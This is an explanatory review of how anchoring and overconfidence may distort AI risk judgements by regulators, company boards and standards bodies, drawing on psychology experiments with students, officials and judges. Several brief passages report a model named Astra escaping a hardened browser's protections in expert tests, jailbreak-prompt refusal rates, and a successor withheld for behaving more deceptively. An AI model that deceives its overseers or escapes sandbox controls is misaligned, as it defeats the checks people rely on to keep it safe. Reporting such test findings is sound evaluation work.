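# Anchoring and overconfidence in decisions about AI risk: the behavioural evidence and what it implies for policy design

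## Risk decisions and what makes a judgement biased

People who govern artificial intelligence have to judge events that have seldom or never happened. They estimate how likely a harm is, guess when a capability or technical standard will arrive, choose the threshold at which stricter duties begin, and decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Psychologists have documented two unintentional errors that could distort all of these judgements. Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number already seen, and overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy warrants. It is much less certain how far regulators, company directors and standards committees make these errors when they deal with AI, or how useful the procedures that might help would be.

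### Who decides

Regulators and legislators are the most visible people making decisions about AI risk. In 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers the most capable models. The state is still working out how to implement it, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to matter for AI governance well outside California. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones.

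The company that built a model usually decides whether to release it, but it is harder to tell who within the company has that authority. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides. A safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Yet Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to settle day-to-day questions such as whether to release a dangerous model, so claims that the board decides are sometimes assumptions.

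Standards committees deserve more attention than they get. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with a legal requirement if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has published in its official journal. The engineers who draft the standard therefore come close to deciding what the law requires. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to do this drafting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

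### Four kinds of judgement

The most familiar kind of risk judgement is a probability of harm. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He presented the figures as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

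Dates also require judgement. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, records that the two organisations missed that deadline and then a later one, August 2025. Partly because the standards were not ready, EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

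One example of a threshold is the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that its Astra model had become the first to reach this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had escaped a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the host computer. The evidence was strong, but someone still had to decide how many systems count as "many".

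In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Part of the evidence came from tests with prompts designed to get round the model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. We cannot tell from the figure alone whether 91.5% is enough. Four weeks later, the company withheld the next version, Astra 6.1, because it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, as Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

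### What "biased" can mean

In everyday speech a biased judgement is an unfair one. Researchers on judgement use the word more narrowly, and in at least three ways.

A judgement can depart from the truth on average. Suppose a safety filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and three reviewers estimate the figure before anyone measures it. If they answer 18%, 20% and 22%, their average is 20%, and the panel has a bias of 10 percentage points. Suppose that another panel answers 0%, 10% and 20%. Its average is exactly right, although two of its three members are badly wrong. That second panel has scatter (many authors call it noise) and no bias. The two add up in a simple way:

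average squared error = bias² + variance of the estimates

For the panel that clusters around 20%, the sum is 100 + 2.7 = 102.7. For the panel that spreads around the truth, it is 0 + 66.7 = 66.7. The distinction between bias and scatter matters because averaging independent judges' estimates reduces scatter but leaves a shared bias unchanged. If every member of a committee has read the same consultant's figure, adding members will not help much.

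A judgement can also be inconsistent with other judgements by the same person, which can be checked without knowing the truth. Christiano's figures of 4% for the first year and 15% over three years are consistent. A steady risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so 15% implies that he expects the yearly risk to grow. A three-year figure of 3% would have contradicted the 4% for the first year, whatever the real risk is.

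Finally, a judgement can go beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose a model attempts nothing forbidden in 100 tests. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still produce that result about one time in twenty, so a reviewer who concludes that the model never misbehaves has claimed too much, even if the conclusion happens to be true.

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so only the tests of consistency and evidence are available for the gravest AI risks. If two groups have the same information but give different estimates because an experimenter showed them different arbitrary numbers, the experimenter can still tell that at least one group has made an error, without knowing the true probability.

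### Incentives and deliberate caution

Many bad decisions involve no error of judgement. A director might believe that a model carries a serious risk and vote to release it anyway because the release will make money. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, raised this worry about OpenAI, whose foundation and commercial arm have many directors in common. She told Stokel-Walker that in such a position it is hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Industry capture, in which a regulator or standards body comes to serve the firms it oversees, is a similar problem. A standards body run by the largest developers could adopt lax rules even if every member's estimates were accurate. Asking such people to list reasons why they might be wrong would accomplish little. The remedy is to change who appoints them, pays them and can overrule them.

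People tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports a conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two experiments with German citizens in which attitudes towards AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas tested. Because the participants were members of the public and the study concerned attitudes, not money, it only indirectly supports the idea that owning shares would bias a director's beliefs.

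Caution is the case that critics most often mistake for bias. Suppose that delaying a release costs one unit, that the harm it would prevent costs 50, and that delay prevents the harm for certain. Write *p* for the probability of harm, *C* for the cost of delay and *L* for the loss if the harm occurs. Delay is worthwhile whenever

*p* × *L* > *C*, that is, whenever *p* > *C*/*L*

which here means whenever the probability exceeds 2%. An official who faces 100 releases, each with a 4% chance of harm, should delay them all. About 96 of those delays will look needless afterwards. The policy is still right, because the four harms it prevents would have cost 200 units and the delays cost 100. The official has not overestimated anything. Bias would enter if the official talked the 4% up to 40% to make the delay easier to defend, or counted the costs on one side only. Those costs are real on both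 sides: OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate defensive security work, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

How large *L* is, and for whom, is partly a question of values. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who list five tasks for a regulator in any risk-based system: define who or what is at risk, set the tolerable level of risk, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and tie the categories to resources. Research on bias bears most directly on the third task, and it cannot establish what level of risk people ought to tolerate. Fry adds that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm. If that is right, officials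 have no value of *p* to use in the formula above for these technologies and must choose on other grounds.

This makes it hard to tell from a single outcome whether a judgement was biased. The missed European deadlines could equally reflect over-optimism about how fast committees work, deadlines that the Commission set tight on purpose, or disputes among the members. OpenAI's two decisions on Astra are just as hard to interpret, because sound judgement, error or commercial calculation could each lead a company to approve a model or withhold one. Asking decision-makers to state their probability estimate separately from their recommendation would at least show whether the dispute is about the estimate or the recommendation.

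### Calibration and the Brier score

When decision-makers state probabilities, researchers can check them against what later happens. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

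| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer delays a major release | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A standards body meets its deadline | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The legislature passes a new AI law | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18. Someone who answered 0.5 to everything would score 0.25, so the analyst did somewhat better than that. If the analyst had rounded each forecast to certainty (1, 1 and 0), the score would have been 0.33, worse than answering 0.5 throughout, because squaring the gaps heavily penalises a single confident miss.

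Three forecasts are far too few to establish calibration, which needs many forecasts at each level of probability. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If one in ten AI models turns out to have a serious flaw, an inspector who says "10%" about every model is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone identify the flawed ones.

Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to score. If a year passes without catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a 4% chance scores 0.0016, and a forecaster who gave it no chance scores 0. One such year barely distinguishes them, and after an irreversible catastrophe there may be no one left to score the forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage reproduced in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), reject any attempt to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI: "We have no past data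 to calibrate our predictions." They are right that no track record exists for the event itself, but forecasters can build one on nearer questions, such as when a model will pass a given test. A poor record on those questions would be a reason to distrust their larger claims, though a good record would be weaker reassurance, since skill on short-term questions may not extend to long-term ones.

### Kinds of evidence, and how far they reach

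Four kinds of study help show whether people who make decisions about AI risk make these errors. Field studies of real decisions deserve the most weight as evidence of what happens in practice, followed by records of real forecasts, survey experiments with officials, and experiments with students. The order is nearly reversed when the aim is to isolate a cause.

Student experiments are cheap and easy to control. A researcher who randomly shows half the participants a high number and the rest a low one can be confident that the number caused any difference in their answers. But such an experiment cannot show that an experienced official, with staff, several weeks and a reputation at stake, would respond the same way. Researchers who have compared politicians with ordinary people disagree on this. *In a league of their own*, a book chapter on politicians' judgement, cites one study that found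 mostly similarities, another that found mostly differences and a third whose findings fell in between.

A survey experiment solves part of the problem by recruiting the officials themselves and giving them different versions of a question. Because the versions are assigned at random, researchers can still tell what caused a difference in the answers. The task is still artificial, because officials typically read a short scenario alone, with no colleagues to object and no consequences for a poor answer. Officials who agree to take part may also differ from those who do not.

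Records of real forecasts can show poor calibration directly, because people committed to their forecasts before the outcome was known. The records seldom show what caused it, because nobody randomly assigned the forecasters to see different numbers. They also cover only questions that resolve soon enough to score.

Field studies of real decisions capture the pressures that experiments leave out, and only they can show how much an error matters in practice. However, they usually can't rule out other explanations. A regulator who keeps a threshold close to last year's figure may be anchored to it, or may have checked the figure and found it sound. Researchers can tell these apart only when the setting happens to include random variation, for example when cases are assigned to officials at random.

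Few studies have tested AI regulators, and even opinion surveys of them are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of what US policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Such surveys record attitudes but do not test for errors. *Regulating AI* (2026) comes closer to actual policymaking by analysing reports from AI committees in US state governments, but a finished report seldom shows what number a member first had in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over repeated rounds, but the participants were experts on AI risk, not a sample of regulators. None of this work randomly gave AI officials different starting numbers and compared their answers,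 which would test directly for anchoring.

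## What anchoring is and how it is measured

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how an arbitrary starting number affects people's estimates. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

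The 10 and the 65 are anchors. A number can be an anchor whether or not it carries information, but its pull on an estimate counts as anchoring only where it exceeds what that information justifies. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so it justified no change in people's estimates.

The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect as a fraction of the distance between the anchors:

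anchoring index = (high-anchor estimate − low-anchor estimate) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the two groups' answers differed by as much as the anchors did, as they would if everyone repeated the anchor they were given.

The result depends partly on which anchors the researcher picks. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), dealt with this by first asking a separate group for estimates without an anchor. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors, so that both were unusual but believable. The median unanchored guess for the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. With anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles, the medians were 300 and 1,500 miles, which gives an index of 0.62.

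The index describes how strongly a group of people anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing tests do not reliably measure how prone a particular person is to anchoring. A regulator therefore could not use such a test to pick panel members who resist anchoring.

### Three explanations and the remedies they suggest

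Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Suppose someone finds any answer between 25% and 45% plausible, and stops at the first plausible answer she reaches. If she starts from 65%, she rejects 65%, 60%, 55% and 50% and stops at 45%, but if she starts from 10%, she rejects 10%, 15% and 20% and stops at 25%.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote this idea as a formula:

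adjustment after time *t* = step size × number of steps completed by time *t*

until the person reaches her last step. If the woman in the example takes a second over each step and has only two seconds, she will answer 55 or 20, and the gap between the two answers will grow from 20 points to 35. On this account hurry makes anchoring worse, and the natural remedies are more time and more effort.

The same researchers tested the prediction in four preregistered experiments with 898 people. In the largest, 368 people estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat, and some of them had a seven-second limit. Those with the limit answered in about 4 seconds on average and the others in about 10, but the anchors affected both groups about equally. Across the four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from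 zero. Röseler and colleagues rejected the model in its current form, but they still think people adjust in some way, perhaps in both directions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, gives that view some support. Anchoring was stronger when participants had a second mental task, as an adjustment theory would predict, but incentives made little or no difference.

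Another explanation is selective retrieval. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first considers whether it might cost 40,000. That brings expensive cars to mind, and they are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. If this explanation is right, extra time will not help much, because people will spend it on the same one-sided facts. They need to think of reasons why the anchor may be wrong, which psychologists call consider-the-opposite.

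Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested anchoring on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel and asked each expert what it was worth, after telling some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000. He asked half of the experts for reasons his figure might be wrong before they gave their own estimates.

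| | Average estimate, low anchor (marks) | Average estimate, high anchor (marks) | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 0.47 |
| Counter-arguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 0.16 |

The counter-arguments removed about two-thirds of the gap. That is encouraging for anyone reviewing a developer's figures, though each of the four groups had only 15 people, and pricing a used car is a familiar task with quick feedback. Röseler and colleagues think later experiments have refuted selective retrieval, the theory behind the remedy, and the metastudy's results also fit it poorly. In a second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues, with 31 students, listing arguments moved estimates in the direction of those arguments, whichever anchor the students had seen. Counter-arguments may therefore push estimates away from the anchor without weakening the anchor's own effect.

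The third explanation is that the anchor changes how people use the answer scale without changing their beliefs. After thinking about 5,000 marks, a person may feel that 3,000 is a small sum, and so put a higher figure on an Opel they consider "fairly cheap". In that case, arguments about the car would not address the problem. It would be better to ask for the answer in another form, or to ask directly what the person would do.

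*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) fits this account. It found that irrelevant anchors strongly affected doctors' estimates of risk but not their choice of treatment, and that holding the doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the effect. Another possible explanation is that treatment choice is too coarse a measure to register the change. A doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 10% will make the same choice whether the estimate is 30% or 50%. Under either interpretation, anchoring might distort an AI regulator's risk estimate without changing its decision. But if a rule ties a duty directly to the estimate, the distortion will affect the decision too.

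Keeping the anchor out of sight should reduce its effect whichever explanation is right. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) studied a formal method for comparing options, in which an analyst helps a decision-maker find the point halfway in value between the best and worst levels of an attribute such as cost. The analyst normally starts by suggesting a point. In an experiment with 320 people, that suggestion changed the options' final scores. Leaving it out reduced the effect, and so did adding a second starting point on the opposite side. The participants were not officials, but the result suggests that a procedure that looks rigorous can introduce an anchor of its own.

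### The replication record

Unlike many famous findings in psychology, anchoring has held up well when other laboratories have repeated the standard experiment, in which people consider a number and then estimate the same quantity. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples from several countries, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. People told that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants estimated its population at 1.03 million on average, while those told that it has fewer than 5 million estimated 3 million.

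Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person shown a high anchor will give a higher estimate than a random person shown a low one about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. It varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

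Numbers that merely happen to be nearby seem to have little effect on people's estimates. An early experiment suggested that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, found no reliable effect in three similar studies, although standard anchoring worked well in the same research. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated a related experiment on sales estimates. According to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a database of replications, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. A large number on a poster that an official passes on the way to a meeting therefore probably has little influence on their judgement. A briefing paper that opens with a proposed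 threshold is much closer to the conditions in which anchoring is strong.

Schley and Weingarten found that visibly random numbers had weaker effects than other anchors, and sometimes none. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and then asked for the lowest price they would accept. The random price had no detectable effect on their answers. This raises the question of how much ordinary anchoring is an error, though it does not overturn the wheel experiment, because deciding what a bottle is worth to oneself differs from estimating a fact.

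### When moving towards a number is reasonable

Outside the laboratory, people usually mention numbers for a reason. Collins gives the example of a buyer bidding for a four-bedroom house, who can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the difference. If that price turns out to be misleading, the buyer will make a worse bid, but using it was not necessarily a bias. Collins was responding to research on people who follow AI advice, but the point applies just as well to a regulator who reads an expert's forecast.

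Suppose that an official expects a technical standard to take 12 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months. A colleague predicts 24 months, and this colleague's forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 8 months. If the two sources of error are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence) gives the colleague's figure a weight of

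4² / (4² + 8²) = 16/80 = 0.2

and the official should move to 12 + 0.2 × (24 − 12) = 14.4 months. Had the colleague said 6 months, the right answer would have been 10.8. Now imagine two officials with the same initial beliefs, one of whom hears "24" and the other "6". Their estimates will differ by 3.6 months and the anchors by 18, so the anchoring index is 0.2, although neither official has made a mistake. If the 24 and the 6 had come from a wheel of fortune, the correct weight would have been zero and any gap would have been an error.

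A second defence of anchoring is that thinking takes time and effort. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder and colleagues (2017) argue that it can be rational to stop adjusting early, because at some point the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the effort of another step. This is convincing for a guess about the length of a river, but much less so for an agency that has six months to set a threshold for a whole industry, because the effort of another day's thought is very small compared with the consequences of a bad figure.

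A gap between two groups is therefore not enough to show error. The researcher can show it by assigning the anchors at random and making it obvious to participants that the numbers carry no information, for example by rolling dice in front of them. Alternatively, the researcher can work out how much weight the number deserved, perhaps from an adviser's track record, and show that people gave it more. Much of the literature does neither. The Chicago question included true facts about the city's population, which ought to influence an estimate. In the house-cat experiment, Röseler and colleagues presented the anchor as another participant's answer.

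Some of the average effect in the literature is therefore probably reasonable use of information. The metastudy supports this, since anchoring was weaker when the anchors were less informative. But reasonable use cannot explain all of the effect. The wheel of fortune moved people's answers by 20 points, and the 31 students in the second German experiment showed clear anchoring even though the researchers had stressed that the anchors were random.

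### Status quo bias, framing and decoys

Policy debates often put several other effects under the heading of anchoring. They need different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. Suppose a regulator keeps last year's threshold of 10. She shows status quo bias if she privately estimates that 20 would be best but dislikes change or fears blame for it, and anchoring if the old figure has pulled her estimate itself down to 12. Here too, asking for the estimate separately from the recommendation helps to tell the two apart.

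Framing changes how a choice is described but not its content. In the classic problem, which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues also replicated, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble becomes more popular when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Everyone has the same figures, so no estimate has changed. Presenting the outcomes both ways is an obvious precaution against framing, but it would not counter an anchor.

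The decoy effect occurs when adding an inferior option changes how people choose between two others. Suppose one inspection plan costs £1 million and catches 60% of flaws, while another costs £2 million and catches 80%. Adding a third plan that costs £2 million but catches only 70% can make the 80% plan more popular, because it is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. This can happen even when people judge every cost and detection rate correctly, and removing the inferior plan removes the effect.

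### When the first number is one's own

People can also generate their own anchors. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which Sun and colleagues recount, people had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result. Both groups had the same information, so the difference between their estimates was not a sensible response to evidence.

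Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, examined repeated estimates of the same task. At a Sydney laboratory, 93 people with an average age of about 21 estimated how long they would take to judge 400 comparisons between two-digit numbers correctly, then did the task. They did this three times, without clocks or feedback on their times, and were paid for both accurate estimates and fast work. Before the first round only, one group considered whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, and another whether it would take more or less than 20. A third group saw no anchor.

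| Round | Median estimate, 3-minute anchor | Median estimate, no anchor | Median estimate, 20-minute anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 min | 8.0 min | 14.8 min | 0.55 |
| 2 | 5.8 min | 10.0 min | 14.5 min | 0.51 |
| 3 | 7.0 min | 9.2 min | 13.0 min | 0.35 |

The three groups took about equally long to do the task, with medians of 11 to 12 minutes in the first round and around 10 in the last. In the first round, participants may reasonably have taken the experimenters' number as a hint. By the third round they had done the task twice, so a question asked before the first round should have counted for very little, but it still had more than half of its original effect. The anchors also affected participants' memories. When they looked back on the last round, their median estimate of how long it had taken was 6 minutes in the low-anchor group and just over 12 in the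 high-anchor group.

The participants who were given no anchor seem to have anchored on their own first estimates, which Lorko and colleagues call self-anchoring. The researchers divided this group into people with low and high first estimates. The median estimates of the two halves were 5.5 and 13.3 minutes in the first round and still 7.0 and 11.8 minutes in the third, although both halves worked at about the same speed. The evidence for self-anchoring is weaker than for the external anchors, because the first estimates were not randomly assigned. Some people may have a poor sense of time, which would lead them to make similar errors in every round whether or not they remembered their first answer.

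Having officials write down their own estimates before they see anyone else's protects them from other people's numbers but may anchor them to their own first guess. In Sydney, experience alone reduced the effect only slowly, and the same may be true for a committee that reviews its own forecast without finding out how the last one turned out. Lorko and colleagues suspect that feedback would have removed the effect, but they did not test this. They did test replacing judgement with a simple rule, which predicted that everyone would take the average time from the previous round. In the third round, the rule's predictions were off by 128 seconds on average, compared with 227 seconds for the participants' own estimates.

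## Anchoring among public officials and judges

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or volunteers with no official duties. Researchers have also tested public employees and judges, who choose numbers at work that bind other people. None of the participants regulated AI, but their jobs are closer to an AI official's than a student's is. (A study of Polish regulators also included an "anchoring" test, but that test measured the decoy effect.)

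### A reply deadline and a performance rating

Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,221 public employees in the United Kingdom for *Designing to Debias* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 31% were managers. Two in five worked in education, nearly a quarter in health care, and only 15% in administration, probably the closest group to regulators.

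Every participant did two tasks. In the first, they imagined that they ran the public relations office of a medium-sized municipality, and set the maximum number of working days that staff could take to answer a citizen's email. Some first considered whether the limit should be higher or lower than 2 days, and others whether it should be higher or lower than 90. In the second task, participants rated a subordinate out of 100. She had met most of her goals, had good interpersonal skills and had shown moderate creativity. Some participants read that they had given her 51 the year before, and others 91.

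The researchers split the participants at random into four groups of about 300. Two groups saw the low anchors and two saw the high ones. One group in each pair also had to consider the opposite, by writing down two reasons against the anchor before answering. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because, in earlier research on hindsight bias, asking for two had helped and asking for ten had not. People who struggle to think of more reasons may conclude that the anchor was right.

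| | Average, low anchor | Average, high anchor | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, anchor only | 3.69 days | 23.73 days | 20.04 | 0.23 |
| Deadline, two reasons first | 5.20 days | 19.00 days | 13.80 | 0.16 |
| Rating, anchor only | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 | 0.46 |
| Rating, two reasons first | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 | 0.25 |

Listing reasons reduced the gap between the deadlines by 31%, from 20.04 to 13.80, and the gap between the ratings by 47%, from 18.55 to 9.83. These reductions are smaller than the two-thirds found among German car experts, but the sample was about 20 times as large. In both tasks, roughly three-quarters of the reduction came from the high-anchor group.

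Managers were not consistently less susceptible to anchoring than other employees. The anchors moved managers' deadlines less (a gap of 15.4 days against 22.0) but their ratings more (20.8 points against 17.5). Listing reasons reduced the managers' gap by only 14% on deadlines and 57% on ratings. Each group contained only about 95 managers, and the researchers had not planned this comparison, so the differences may be due to chance.

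Some of the influence of last year's score on the ratings was probably reasonable, because people who did well last year tend to do well this year and the description of the employee contained little detail. If last year's score deserved a weight of 0.3, for example, only 0.16 of the anchoring index of 0.46 would be error, and the people who listed reasons, whose index was 0.25, would have given the score slightly too little weight. Nobody knows the right weight, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the 0.46 was a mistake.

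The deadlines are a better test, because nobody told participants that the 2 or the 90 came from anyone who knew about emails. Even so, some may have assumed that a researcher would ask about 90 days only if 90 was a sensible possibility.

### Correction or compliance

A more serious problem with the remedy is that its prompts hinted at which way to adjust. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked the low-anchor group why 2 days might be too short and the high-anchor group why 90 might be too long. Participants who simply took the hint would have raised their answers in the first group and lowered them in the second, producing the same convergence in the averages.

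Convergence also does not show that the answers improved, because there was no correct deadline to compare them with. If the best limit was 10 days, both groups moved towards it, but if it was 3 days, the low-anchor group moved away from it.

The evidence for compliance is mixed. Most participants probably thought that 2 days was too short and 90 too long before anyone asked them for reasons, since even without the remedy the averages were 3.69 and 23.73, so the hint added little to what they already believed. But people who saw the rating of 91 without the remedy gave an average of 88.24, so many of them apparently thought it was about right. For them, the instruction to explain why 91 was too high was new information, and the average with the remedy was 6.68 points lower, more than three times the shift in the low-anchor group. Compliance would produce this pattern, although a real correction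 would also be largest where the anchor had most influence.

In a fairer test, researchers would ask some of the people who saw "2 days" why that might be too long. If their answers fell, we would know that the reasons push estimates in whatever direction the researcher chooses. The German experiment with 31 students found something like this. Researchers could also use a question with a known answer and measure accuracy directly.

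A regulator reviewing a developer's estimate usually does not know whether it is too high or too low. An adviser who asks the panel to list reasons why the figure is too low steers the panel towards a higher one. Asking for reasons on both sides would avoid that, but Nagtegaal and colleagues specified a direction because earlier research had found general requests less effective. Their result therefore supports a version of the remedy that an AI agency could seldom use honestly.

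### The Italian originals and a remedy that failed

Nagtegaal and colleagues took both tasks from Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli, who had used them with Italian public managers and employees in 2016. The Italians' average ratings were 71.07 with the low anchor and 88.47 with the high one, almost the same as in Britain. Their average deadlines were much longer than in Britain, at 31.82 days with the low anchor and 53.07 days with the high one.

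The anchors moved the average deadline about equally far in Italy and Britain. The gap between the groups was 21 days in Italy and 20 in Britain, giving anchoring indices of about 0.24 and 0.23. Measured in standard deviations, however, the effect was 0.41 in Italy and 1.37 in Britain, and Nagtegaal and colleagues conclude that anchoring was significantly stronger in their British study. The standardised effect was larger in Britain because the answers there were less scattered. The Italian figures imply a standard deviation of about 52 days (21.25 / 0.41), against about 15 in Britain.

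The difference between countries was also larger than the difference between anchor groups. With the same anchor, Italians allowed 28 or 29 days longer than the British. The law may explain this, because British freedom of information rules have given most public bodies 20 days to answer requests since 2000, while Italy had only just adopted a 30-day limit when the Italians took part. The comparison is rough, since the Italian survey was also longer and covered several biases. Still, it suggests that what officials already regard as normal can matter more than an anchor.

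The Italian team later tested a different remedy in *Behavioral Public HR* (Cantarelli, Bellé and Belardinelli, 2018), a survey of 602 nursing staff at a local health authority in northern Italy, about a third of those approached. Participants rated either a subordinate or themselves after reading that last year's score was 51 or 91. The high score raised this year's rating by 13.82 points on average, an anchoring index of 0.35. Explaining to some participants beforehand that last year's score should not influence this year's made no difference.

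Explaining an influence can sometimes help people resist it. In the same survey, participants chose between two diagnostic instruments at the same price, one of which was slightly better. When regional guidelines recommended the worse one, 30% chose it, compared with 15% when nobody made a recommendation. Among people who had read an explanation of how such pressure works, only 11% followed the guidelines. The groups had about 60 people each, so the figures are rough. A plausible reason the explanation helped here but not with anchoring is that a nurse can see which instrument is better and choose it, whereas she cannot see what rating she would have given without the anchor.

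Unlike the Italian nurses, the British participants wrote reasons and also learned which way to move their answers. Either difference could explain why the British remedy worked and the nurses' training did not. Nobody has yet separated the two effects among public employees.

### Judges and random demands

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether plainly random numbers influence judges despite their legal training and the statutory limits they work within.

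*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment in which practising German judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

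The judges may not have believed that the number was random, so in a further experiment junior lawyers threw dice themselves and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Afterwards 79% of the lawyers said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it had affected their sentences.

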